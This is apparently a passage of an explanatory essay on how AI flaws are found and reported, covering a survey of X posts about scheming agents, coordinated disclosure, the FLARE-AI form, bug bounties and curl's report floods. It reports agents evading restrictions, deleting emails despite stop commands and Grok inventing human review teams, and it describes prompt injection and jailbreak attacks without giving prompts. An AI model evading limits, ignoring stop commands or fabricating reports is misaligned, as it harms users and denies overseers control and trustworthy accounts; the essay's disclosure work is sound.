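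The case is unusually well documented for a user's report, because the rejected change and the blog post were both public. It was harder to establish whether a person had told the agent to attack Shambaugh, who could see only what the agent had published. The agent's owner later shared its system prompt, which contained no explicit request for such behaviour. This makes a deliberate attack by the owner less likely, if the owner shared everything relevant.

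### Searching public posts

Most users who see an agent misbehave post a screenshot rather than a detailed account. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched for such posts on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developer or user doesn't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions or lying.

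The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or surprise, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap AI model removed the 94.6% that were plainly irrelevant, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that had a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. Of the scored posts, 895 scored 5 or higher. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

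In some of these cases, an agent got around a restriction. One agent that lost access to a Discord chat kept posting from another agent's account. An agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages despite repeated commands to stop. In other cases, an AI made false claims. Over several months, Grok invented review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that it said were handling a user's edits to an online encyclopedia.

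The study found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Several new agent products came out during those months, so the increase in incidents could reflect wider use as much as worse behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, because they don't know how many conversations took place without incident.

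### How far posts can be trusted

Users can fake screenshots. When people mocked strange AI Overviews soon after the feature's US launch in May 2024, Google complained in *AI Overviews* of "a very large number of faked screenshots" among the real ones. A link to a shared conversation is much harder to fake, but it covers only chats, not what an agent does on someone's computer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told Claude to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and posts with unclear context, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. They did not routinely contact the people who posted.

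To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts and the researchers compared nine AI models with them. Claude matched the experts' agreed scores better than the two experts had matched each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is encouraging, but 52 posts are too few to rule out a low rate of false alarms, which would matter because genuine cases are so rare. If Claude wrongly gave one in 400 irrelevant posts a score of 5 or more, about 460 of the 895 reports would be false alarms. A constant false alarm rate would not explain the 4.9-fold rise, though, because false alarms would have risen only as fast as the number of posts. Another limitation is that Claude judged some incidents that involved Claude.

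Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more.

Even a genuine transcript may not show why an agent did something. When told to clear a cache, Google's coding agent, Antigravity, deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. The failure was serious, but it was probably a misunderstanding. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the most harmful cases they found are hard to attribute to scheming. They also say that a model's written reasoning, the main evidence in some posts, doesn't reliably show what caused its behaviour.

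The collection is most useful as a source of leads. A developer could check its own logs for a behaviour that users have reported, and researchers could try to reproduce it. One good transcript may be enough for either purpose. The count of 698 incidents is not a reliable measure of how often agents scheme, because some of the incidents are probably not scheming and many real ones are never posted on X.

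### Failures that don't spread

Twitter's cropping problem was easy for ordinary users to find because anyone could test it in a minute, and the resulting picture needed almost no explanation. The difference in COMPAS's error rates was arguably far more important, but defendants couldn't find it from their own scores. A defendant may suspect that their score is wrong, but can't see how the software treats thousands of other people.

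The same bias affects the search for misbehaving agents. People who post about AI on X are disproportionately technology professionals and enthusiasts, so their posts probably overrepresent coding tools and underrepresent uses in hospitals, schools and government. Employees may be unable to share transcripts that contain confidential material. People are also probably more likely to post about an agent that deletes a drive than about one that makes small unrequested changes for months, because the deletion makes a better story.

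News coverage can reinforce the bias. Journalists look for clear examples with an identifiable victim or an obvious danger, and databases built from news then draw on their stories. The OECD's entry *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), for example, is based on the Guardian's article. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they collected from X over the same months.

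Harm from health advice is especially likely to stay hidden. Someone wrongly reassured about a liver test by an AI Overview has no reason to complain. If the disease gets worse a year later, the patient and doctor may not connect it with the search. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. This is a little too strong, since doctors did trace the bromide poisoning to a patient's use of ChatGPT. But they had a blood test and a patient who could explain what he had done, and a missed follow-up appointment leaves much less evidence.

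Counting ordinary posts can reveal some of what viral posts miss. Dai and colleagues analysed Reddit's ChatGPT forum and found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Someone tracking the forum could have seen this almost as it happened, about a year before the sycophantic update was widely reported. The counts leave out anyone who never posted about such use, so they can't show how many ChatGPT users were doing it. They also can't show whether the new model caused the increase.

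## How a finding reaches someone who can fix it

Many people who find a flaw in an AI system post it online, where the team that could fix it may never see it. Software security has a more reliable procedure called coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed time. Several groups are trying to adapt this procedure to AI.

### Coordinated disclosure in software security

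Suppose a researcher discovers that a web server will send its password file to anyone who makes a certain request. She privately tells the vendor, the company that makes the server, how to reproduce the problem. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the vulnerability and starts work on a fix. They agree on a publication date, often about 90 days after the report. By then the vendor should have released the fix, and the researcher publishes her findings so that customers know why they need to update. If the vendor has done nothing, she can publish anyway, which gives it a reason to act.

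The procedure gets harder when dozens of companies use the flawed code. The researcher may not know who they all are, and the first company to release a fix could reveal the flaw to people who want to attack the others. A coordinator can contact all the companies and arrange a single date for releasing fixes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. There is also a process for disputes about whether a flaw deserves an entry in the CVE catalogue, and MITRE, the non-profit that manages the catalogue, makes the final decision.

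There is some evidence that the pressure works. Longpre and colleagues cite 2010 research in which Ashish Arora and others found that disclosure greatly sped up vendors' fixes.

The procedure can work for AI too. In 2023 Google researchers and others found a prompt that made ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI privately, waited 90 days and then published. But this flaw was unusually similar to a software vulnerability, because other people could reproduce it, nobody thought the behaviour was acceptable, and there was one obvious company to tell.

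### What changes with AI

A web server flaw that exposes the password file does so every time, whereas an AI model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Everyone expects some errors from a model, so the person reporting a failure has to show a pattern. That person could mislead the vendor by sending only the failed attempts, and the vendor could dismiss a real pattern as bad luck.

This variation also makes a fix harder to check. If a flaw appears in 15% of attempts, there is a 44% chance that five attempts in a row will be clean even if the fix did nothing (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). With twenty attempts, that chance falls to about 4%.

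A programmer can often fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model, add a filter or change its instructions. Any of these can leave some forms of the problem in place, and a later model may bring the flaw back. Cattell and colleagues therefore want vendors to keep the examples from each accepted report and retest them periodically. Outsiders can't easily do this, because an online service can change without showing users a new version number.

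People may also disagree about whether something is a flaw. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation system, which applies a complicated rulebook to billions of people. A finder could collect a set of wrongly removed posts that looks damning but reflects only the system's normal error rate. Facebook could also reject a valid report by citing statistics that nobody outside the company can check.

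One flaw can affect many developers. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company LayerX found in AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Convincing the underlying model that it was playing a game could lead the browser to try to hack a website. LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem. Someone who reported it to only one company would have left the others' users exposed, unless that company shared the report. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share such reports with competitors.

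### The first proposals and a trial

In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI. The vendor would publish a detailed statement of its system's purpose and known limits. A finder would submit inputs, the resulting outputs, and an explanation of how those outputs contradict the statement. The vendor would check whether the examples support the claim and whether the behaviour contradicts the statement. If the vendor rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential company data before deciding.

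Under a "common use" clause, flaws in a particular use become reportable once enough people use the model that way, even if the vendor never intended it. This limits how far a vendor can avoid reports by leaving risky uses out of its statement. Cattell and colleagues don't specify how many people are enough.

That August, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas tried out the scheme on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They competed for cash prizes and filed 200 reports over two days. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the judging of each report as a small peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they contained a single example of a known kind of failure. Software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide attempts in which the model behaved well. Spot checks showed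 that some reports contradicted their own data.

Some decisions required specialist knowledge, such as whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. Others had no clear answer, because a reply that is harmful to one user may be appropriate for another, and taboos differ between countries. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

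The trial did uncover real problems. While reviewing the reports, the judges found that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse rather than blocking the reply, and OLMo didn't always follow that instruction.

In another, less impressive case, a participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges responded by changing OLMo's documentation to say the model was not meant for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues believe this makes harm much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, since the model had not changed and few people read a model's documentation before asking it a question.

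The event was also a weak test of independent appeals because the judges came from OLMo's own safety programme, although volunteers helped participants make their case. McGregor and colleagues say the event would not have succeeded without the chance to talk to participants in real time, which a developer receiving thousands of reports online could not easily do.

The next proposal dealt more directly with flaws that affect several companies. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a paper with 34 authors that makes three main recommendations:

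- Finders should use a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. Where outputs vary, the report should say how often the bad ones appear.
- Each developer should run a disclosure programme that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Finders should be able to remain anonymous while still discussing the flaw with the company, and those who follow the programme's rules should have protection from legal action.
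- A new Disclosure Coordination Center should pass reports to everyone who might need to act, including developers, app makers, the sites that host models and government agencies. It would also decide how long to wait before telling the public, and handle companies' requests for more time.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

For a 2026 study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Some were security researchers who tried an early version of a new form by reporting flaws they had already found.

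Many AI researchers did not know that reporting channels existed, particularly those run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The study gives no figures for this. Ordinary users are unlikely to know more than people who look for flaws professionally.

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Nine provide a route to publication, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. The forms have from 7 to 53 fields. The table shows seven of these systems and FLARE-AI, the form the researchers later built.

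| System | Products covered | Problems covered | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google (AI bug programme) | Google's | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI (content form) | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
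| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | All incidents | No | 15 | 53 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | 6 | 17–30 |

Forms for reporting vulnerabilities exclude much of what clinicians and other domain experts find. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a drug doesn't fit such a form, because it can harm a patient without anyone exploiting it.

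Among the experts, finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. Developers explained that they need to know the model's version and how the person reached it, for example whether they used Claude through Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the finder has already made the flaw public or plans to, which coordinators consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

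A report sent to the right address may still go unanswered. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives an example involving a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated response.

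The two researchers also tried the thumbs-down button in Google's product. They got no acknowledgement and had no way to explain their method. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so he has much better contacts than most people who find failures. But he says developers still dispute how serious his findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

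### The FLARE-AI form

FLARE-AI is meant to replace many separate forms with one. It begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. If the third answer is yes, the site stops the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

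The form requires six items: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, its impact and the time. Contact details are optional. People who know more can fill in up to 30 fields. The site then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, so nobody has to copy the answers into another form.

The finder can download this report or choose who should receive it, and the site suggests recipients based on the answers. By default, the site does not keep a copy, which is sensible because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

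The working service does much less than the published design describes. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released FLARE-AI as a demo on 1 July 2026 and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations. One of its connections is to CERT/CC, where staff review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage.

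FLARE-AI's developers don't appear to have published usage figures since the launch. No one has measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues list as future research. Trial sessions with security researchers helped the developers remove confusing terms and add missing options, but the easier form will only be useful if someone acts on the reports it collects.

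An easier form could also produce more reports than anyone can handle. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, raised this concern with Knight. Software security already has this problem. In *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*, Otto (2026) reports that some open-source maintainers have stopped accepting security reports because AI tools generate so many of them.

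Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues particularly about floods of near-identical reports. But duplicate reports of AI flaws can be useful. Fifty similar complaints from different hospitals would be good evidence that an error was not a fluke, so grouping such reports would be better than discarding them.

Other new channels may not help outsiders much. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. But a press release from the office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the programme as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. In July, the US government also launched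 a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which handles flaws that AI discovers in software rather than flaws in the AI itself (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

### A scribe that drops dosing schedules

An invented example shows how far a good report might get today. A hospital nurse notices that an AI scribe often records the name of a drug but leaves out when the patient should take it. She checks 40 notes that should contain a dosing schedule and finds that six don't. She might fill in the form like this:

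| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opening questions | No known harm; no obvious malicious use; no child sexual abuse material |
| System | Name of the scribe; version unknown; underlying model unknown |
| Time | 2–13 November 2026 |
| Description | The clinician said "prednisone, 40 milligrams every morning for five days, then 20 for five days". The note said "prednisone". |
| Expected behaviour | The note includes every dosing instruction the clinician gives |
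| Frequency | 6 of 40 notes |
| How to reproduce | Read the attached script of an invented consultation aloud to the scribe. It left out the schedule in 2 of 10 attempts. |
| Possible impact | Physical harm, if a patient takes the wrong dose or stops a drug too suddenly |
| Already public? | No |

This would count as a hazard under FLARE-AI because no patient has come to harm and there is no obvious way to exploit the flaw. The nurse's count gives a failure rate of 15%, but with only 40 notes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%, assuming these notes are typical. Even so, the count is enough to show that the error wasn't a one-off. The invented script lets other people test the scribe without seeing a real patient's records.

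The hospital should hear first because it can warn staff, check earlier notes or switch the scribe off that day. FLARE-AI sends reports to developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, so the nurse would have to tell her hospital separately. The report could stall there if managers treated each faulty note as an isolated error and just asked staff to correct it.

The report should go next to the scribe's vendor, which can compare the recording, the transcript and the finished note to see where the schedule disappeared. The speech recognition might have missed it, the language model might have left it out of the summary, or the note's template might have had no place for it. But the report could end up in a general feedback queue, and without a version number, the vendor might struggle to reproduce the error.

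If the language model is at fault, its developer also needs to know, because other companies' scribes may use the same model. The nurse probably can't tell which model her scribe uses. FLARE-AI lets her answer "unknown", but then it can't automatically include the right developer. The vendor knows which model it is and has good reason to tell a supplier that might fix the problem, but much less reason to tell rival scribe companies.

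A coordinator could tell them, but the report would be most likely to stall at this step, because each organisation could have a sensible reason for leaving the problem to another. CERT/CC's form covers vulnerabilities, and its staff might reasonably decide that a missing dosing schedule isn't one. The model's developer might reply that the vendor's instructions caused the omission.

Even if the vendor changed something, the nurse might never find out. She could read her script to the scribe again, but if it had been failing 15% of the time, she would need about 20 notes in a row without the error to be fairly confident that the flaw was gone.

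### When to publish

The main argument for publishing a flaw immediately is that people can protect themselves only if they know about it. Publicity can also get results when private contact doesn't. Google explained Med-Gemini's "basilar ganglia" on its page only after Bryan Moore criticised the company in public, and a public outcry led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

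Publishing a flaw also informs people who want to exploit it. If Barton-Cooper had posted his chemical weapons jailbreak, anyone could have copied it before SpaceXAI fixed the flaw, and possibly used it on other companies' models. A mistaken report can cause harm too, because an alarming claim may spread widely before anyone checks it.

Private reporting gives the developer time to prepare a fix, but it can also keep the flaw secret permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for reports of jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants must sign confidentiality agreements that can indefinitely bar them from discussing a flaw. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws that the company has already fixed. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

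Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company, and they may tell other affected developers. The programme covers only one model, Claude Fable 5.

Secrecy may also protect people less than it seems to. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Where jailbreaks are that common, an attacker who doesn't know about one can probably find another.

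A deadline is the usual compromise in software security. Even there, CERT/CC concluded after nearly three decades of coordinating disclosures that many questions about when and how to publish have no single right answer. With AI, there may also be no complete fix when the deadline arrives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that finders should then be free to describe their work in general terms, while keeping the full prompts and harmful outputs private.

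Whether someone has to exploit a flaw for it to do harm is a better guide to when to disclose it than any fixed number of days. Withholding details of a weapons jailbreak can keep them from an attacker. But withholding news of the missing dosing schedules protects nobody, and clinicians will keep signing faulty notes until they are warned. The hospital should warn its staff at once, and the vendor should warn its other customers as soon as it has reproduced the error, even if neither knows the cause.

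A flaw is difficult to disclose when ordinary users need to know about it but the details would help attackers. Suppose an AI email assistant leaks private messages when it reads a specially written email. Its users would want to switch it off immediately, but a full explanation would teach others how to carry out the attack. An early warning could name the product and the feature to disable, but omit the wording of the email until the developer has a fix.

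## How bug bounties work for AI and where they fail

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope. Software companies have used bounties for years, partly because someone who finds a valuable vulnerability could otherwise sell it to attackers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run bounties for their AI products, but most of the flaws that clinicians, lawyers and journalists find would not qualify for payment.

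### From scope to repair

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a platform that handles reports and payments for many companies. By March 2026 it had paid for 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or about twelve a month. The programme covers problems such as flaws that let users reach data or features without permission. It did not cover harmful or mistaken answers. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

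In March 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. For example, a researcher might find that hidden text on a web page can make OpenAI's browser agent send a user's private messages to a stranger, a kind of attack called prompt injection.

The researcher first checks the bounty program's scope. OpenAI (2026) lists hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around its account restrictions. The hidden text counts as a hijacking, so she submits it through Bugcrowd with her evidence.

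OpenAI's staff then try to reproduce the attack, which has to work at least 50% of the time. This rule lets staff check a report with few attempts. If an attack works half the time, staff have a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once in five attempts. If it works 5% of the time, they would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance.

But an attack that works one time in ten can still do a lot of damage. If 10,000 agents visited the page, the attack would hijack about 1,000. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% threshold far too high for this reason. It also quotes programme rules that accept less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show the result was not a fluke, so OpenAI may apply the threshold loosely.

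During triage, OpenAI's safety and security teams decide whether a report is valid and which programme it belongs to. They can move it between the two programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong form doesn't have to start again.

OpenAI pays for reports it accepts. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, put the maximum safety reward at $7,500 and the average of the first two rewards at $500. The Effective Altruism Forum essay later counted six rewards, with a recent average of $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely reason for the low number is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may interpret its scope narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted and rejected.

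Repair is the last step and the hardest to see from outside. Engineers might strip hidden text from web pages, make the agent ask before it sends anything, or retrain the model, but a differently worded attack might get past any of these fixes. The 409 figure counts rewards, and a rewarded report may not have led to a lasting fix.

OpenAI offers much larger rewards for security flaws than for safety flaws. It raised the top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, when it published *Security on the Path to AGI*. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company raised the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average. An ordinary critical vulnerability in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000,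 or $172,000 with bonuses for a high-quality report and for loyalty to the programme. The $172,000 figure is about 23 times the maximum that Quinn reported for a safety flaw.

### Anthropic and Google

The companies also pay for some jailbreaks, but usually in private programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made the model answer all five test questions on dangerous biology. It ran from April to June, covered one model in one product, and accepted only vetted applicants who signed a confidentiality agreement.

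Anthropic has run similar programmes for longer. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for new jailbreaks that worked across high-risk subjects like chemical and biological weapons. A 2025 round paid up to $25,000, and the Effective Altruism Forum essay gives the current maximum as $35,000. In both earlier rounds, participants tested safeguards Anthropic had not yet released. A developer that picks the testers, chooses what they test and controls what they may publish is close to doing internal evaluation, even if it pays by results. Anthropic also opened an ordinary security bounty to the public in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*.

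Google launched a bug bounty specifically for AI in October 2025, having already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are out of scope. In practice, Google pays according to an attack's consequences. A prompt injection that only makes Gemini write something odd earns nothing, but one that makes it leak a user's email can earn one of the higher rewards.

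| Programme | Who can take part | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Anyone | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety | Anyone | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, account abuse | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology (April–June 2026) | Vetted applicants | One prompt that defeats the safeguards on five test questions | $25,000 |
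| Anthropic jailbreaks | Vetted applicants | New techniques that defeat the safeguards on a set of biological questions | $35,000 |
| Google AI | Anyone | Attacks that make AI products leak data or take harmful actions | $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports |

### Findings that would earn nothing

Few of the failures that domain experts and users found would qualify for any of these programmes. The table applies the published rules to some of these failures, assuming each occurred in a product the bounty covers.

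| Finding | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A consultation note leaves out when to take a drug | No reward | An ordinary wrong output, with no attacker |
| A chatbot invents a court case | No reward | Google excludes hallucinations, and OpenAI's list doesn't include them |
| A search summary misleads people about liver tests | No reward | Google treats it as a content problem |
| A chatbot flatters users and endorses their delusions | Probably none | OpenAI would have to make an exception |
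| A risk score makes different errors for black and white defendants | No reward | Nobody has broken into or misused anything |
| A coding agent deletes a user's drive | Possibly a reward | OpenAI pays for harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material |
| A web page tricks an AI browser into attacking a site | Probably a reward | An outsider has hijacked the agent |

OpenAI may pay, case by case, for a flaw outside its list if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the report includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A pharmacist could show that a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, but she probably couldn't tell OpenAI how to change the model.

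Google tells people to report content problems through the feedback buttons in its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and got no response.

AI companies have good reasons not to pay for every wrong answer. A person with a script could collect thousands of them in an afternoon. At OpenAI's $250 minimum, 10,000 wrong answers would cost $2.5 million and might teach the company nothing new.

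Bug bounty programs could demand evidence of a pattern of wrong answers, which a clinician could supply, rather than exclude wrong answers altogether. The lack of a simple fix can't fully explain the exclusion, because a jailbreak that works across biological weapons questions has no simple fix either, and OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for those. They have decided that weapons information is dangerous enough to justify the effort, and a company could decide the same about wrong answers on drug doses.

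The Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests waiting to pay for hallucinations until they are so rare that internal tests no longer find new ones. But a specialist might already be able to report failures that internal tests miss, even while the model still makes plenty of common mistakes.

### Bounties for bias and other harms

In 2021, after users had shown that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured white faces, the company offered prizes to outsiders who could demonstrate other harms. A team led by Rumman Chowdhury gave entrants the model, its code and about a week to work. Entrants scored their own findings with a published rubric, and the first prize was $3,500.

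The winner, a graduate student in Switzerland named Bogdan Kulynych, generated realistic faces and altered them to see which changes raised the software's score. Faces scored higher when they looked slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. Other entrants found that the software tended to crop out people with white hair and favored English text over Arabic. Users who had tested the software themselves had largely missed these harms.

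Twitter had already begun showing most photos uncropped, so the results could change little. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it dismissed most of Chowdhury's team.

A 2024 DEF CON competition offered bounties for finding flaws in OLMo, a language model. The judges scored each report on whether the flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. They paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

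The payments quickly changed what people submitted. To encourage participants whose reports relied on a single bad reply, the judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting examples and kept $500 for proof of a systematic flaw. McGregor and colleagues recount that people could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying for them.

One security engineer was annoyed when the judges rejected his single prompts. He then earned some small rewards, but was annoyed again when the judges stopped paying for jailbreaks. After several conversations with them, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and he earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small rewards.

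Most reports were about getting past OLMo's safeguards, as one might expect from hackers. The person who showed that its legal advice was unreliable had a background in policy research as well as in testing neural networks. The jailbreak reports went to the people working on the next versions of OLMo and its safety filter, while the legal finding led only to a new disclaimer. A bounty meant to find medical or legal errors has to attract people who can recognise them.

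In the autumn of 2024, the US Defense Department organised a round of testing rather than making a standing offer to pay for reported flaws. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and advising on medical questions. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Chowdhury's organisation, Humane Intelligence, conducted the exercise.

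Participants recorded more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, about four each. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) quotes a senior official promising that the findings would play "a crucial role" in the department's AI policies. Andrea Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that the department also planned to turn the findings into datasets for testing other models. A reusable test is better than a disclaimer because a hospital could run it on each new model before buying.

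The figure of 800 is hard to interpret by itself because it counts potential flaws. The official summary doesn't give the share that were confirmed or name any change to a model. At DEF CON, judges checked the reports and sent most of them back.

### The cost of checking reports

Someone has to check every report, including the worthless ones. If checking a report costs c and a share v of reports is valid, then

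cost per valid finding = c/v

If each report takes an hour to check, finding a valid one takes an average of 5 hours when 20% of reports are valid and 50 hours when 2% are. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, those 50 hours cost $5,000. According to Quinn, the average reward in OpenAI's security bounty was $591, so if only 2% of reports were valid, checking would cost more than eight times the reward.

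The best public record of this problem comes from curl, a free tool for transferring data with many billions of installations. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about the security reports he receives. The project had run a bounty since 2019. In September 2025 its security team had seven members, and checking a report usually involved more than one of them and could take from hours to several days (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*).

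By mid-2025 people were using AI to produce plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI "slop" and only 5% were genuine vulnerabilities, so the team had to check 20 reports on average to find one vulnerability. One fake report described a crash in a function that didn't exist and included invented output from a debugging tool.

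He tried several defences, according to LWN, a news site about free software. When he asked reporters to declare their use of AI, three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 he ended the bounty, and the project left HackerOne, the platform that had handled its reports.

Curl returned to HackerOne in March without paying rewards, and the reports were much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, says the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to about 15–16%, even though almost every reporter was now using AI. The cost per valid finding had fallen by about two-thirds.

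The team's workload still went up, because it depends on the total number of reports, N, and not on the share that are valid:

total checking time = N × c

In mid-2025 curl received about two reports a week, but during one stretch of October 2026 it received about ten a day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026). If each report took four hours, the work would have risen from 8 hours a week to 40 hours a day, or nearly six hours a day for each member of a team of seven. The time per report has probably grown too. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from the same month, notes that better reports take longer to check, since a report can describe a bug correctly and in detail but still be wrong about whether it is a security risk. Several people may also run the same AI tool and report the same bug.

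In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concerns about his working hours.

### The flood of 2026

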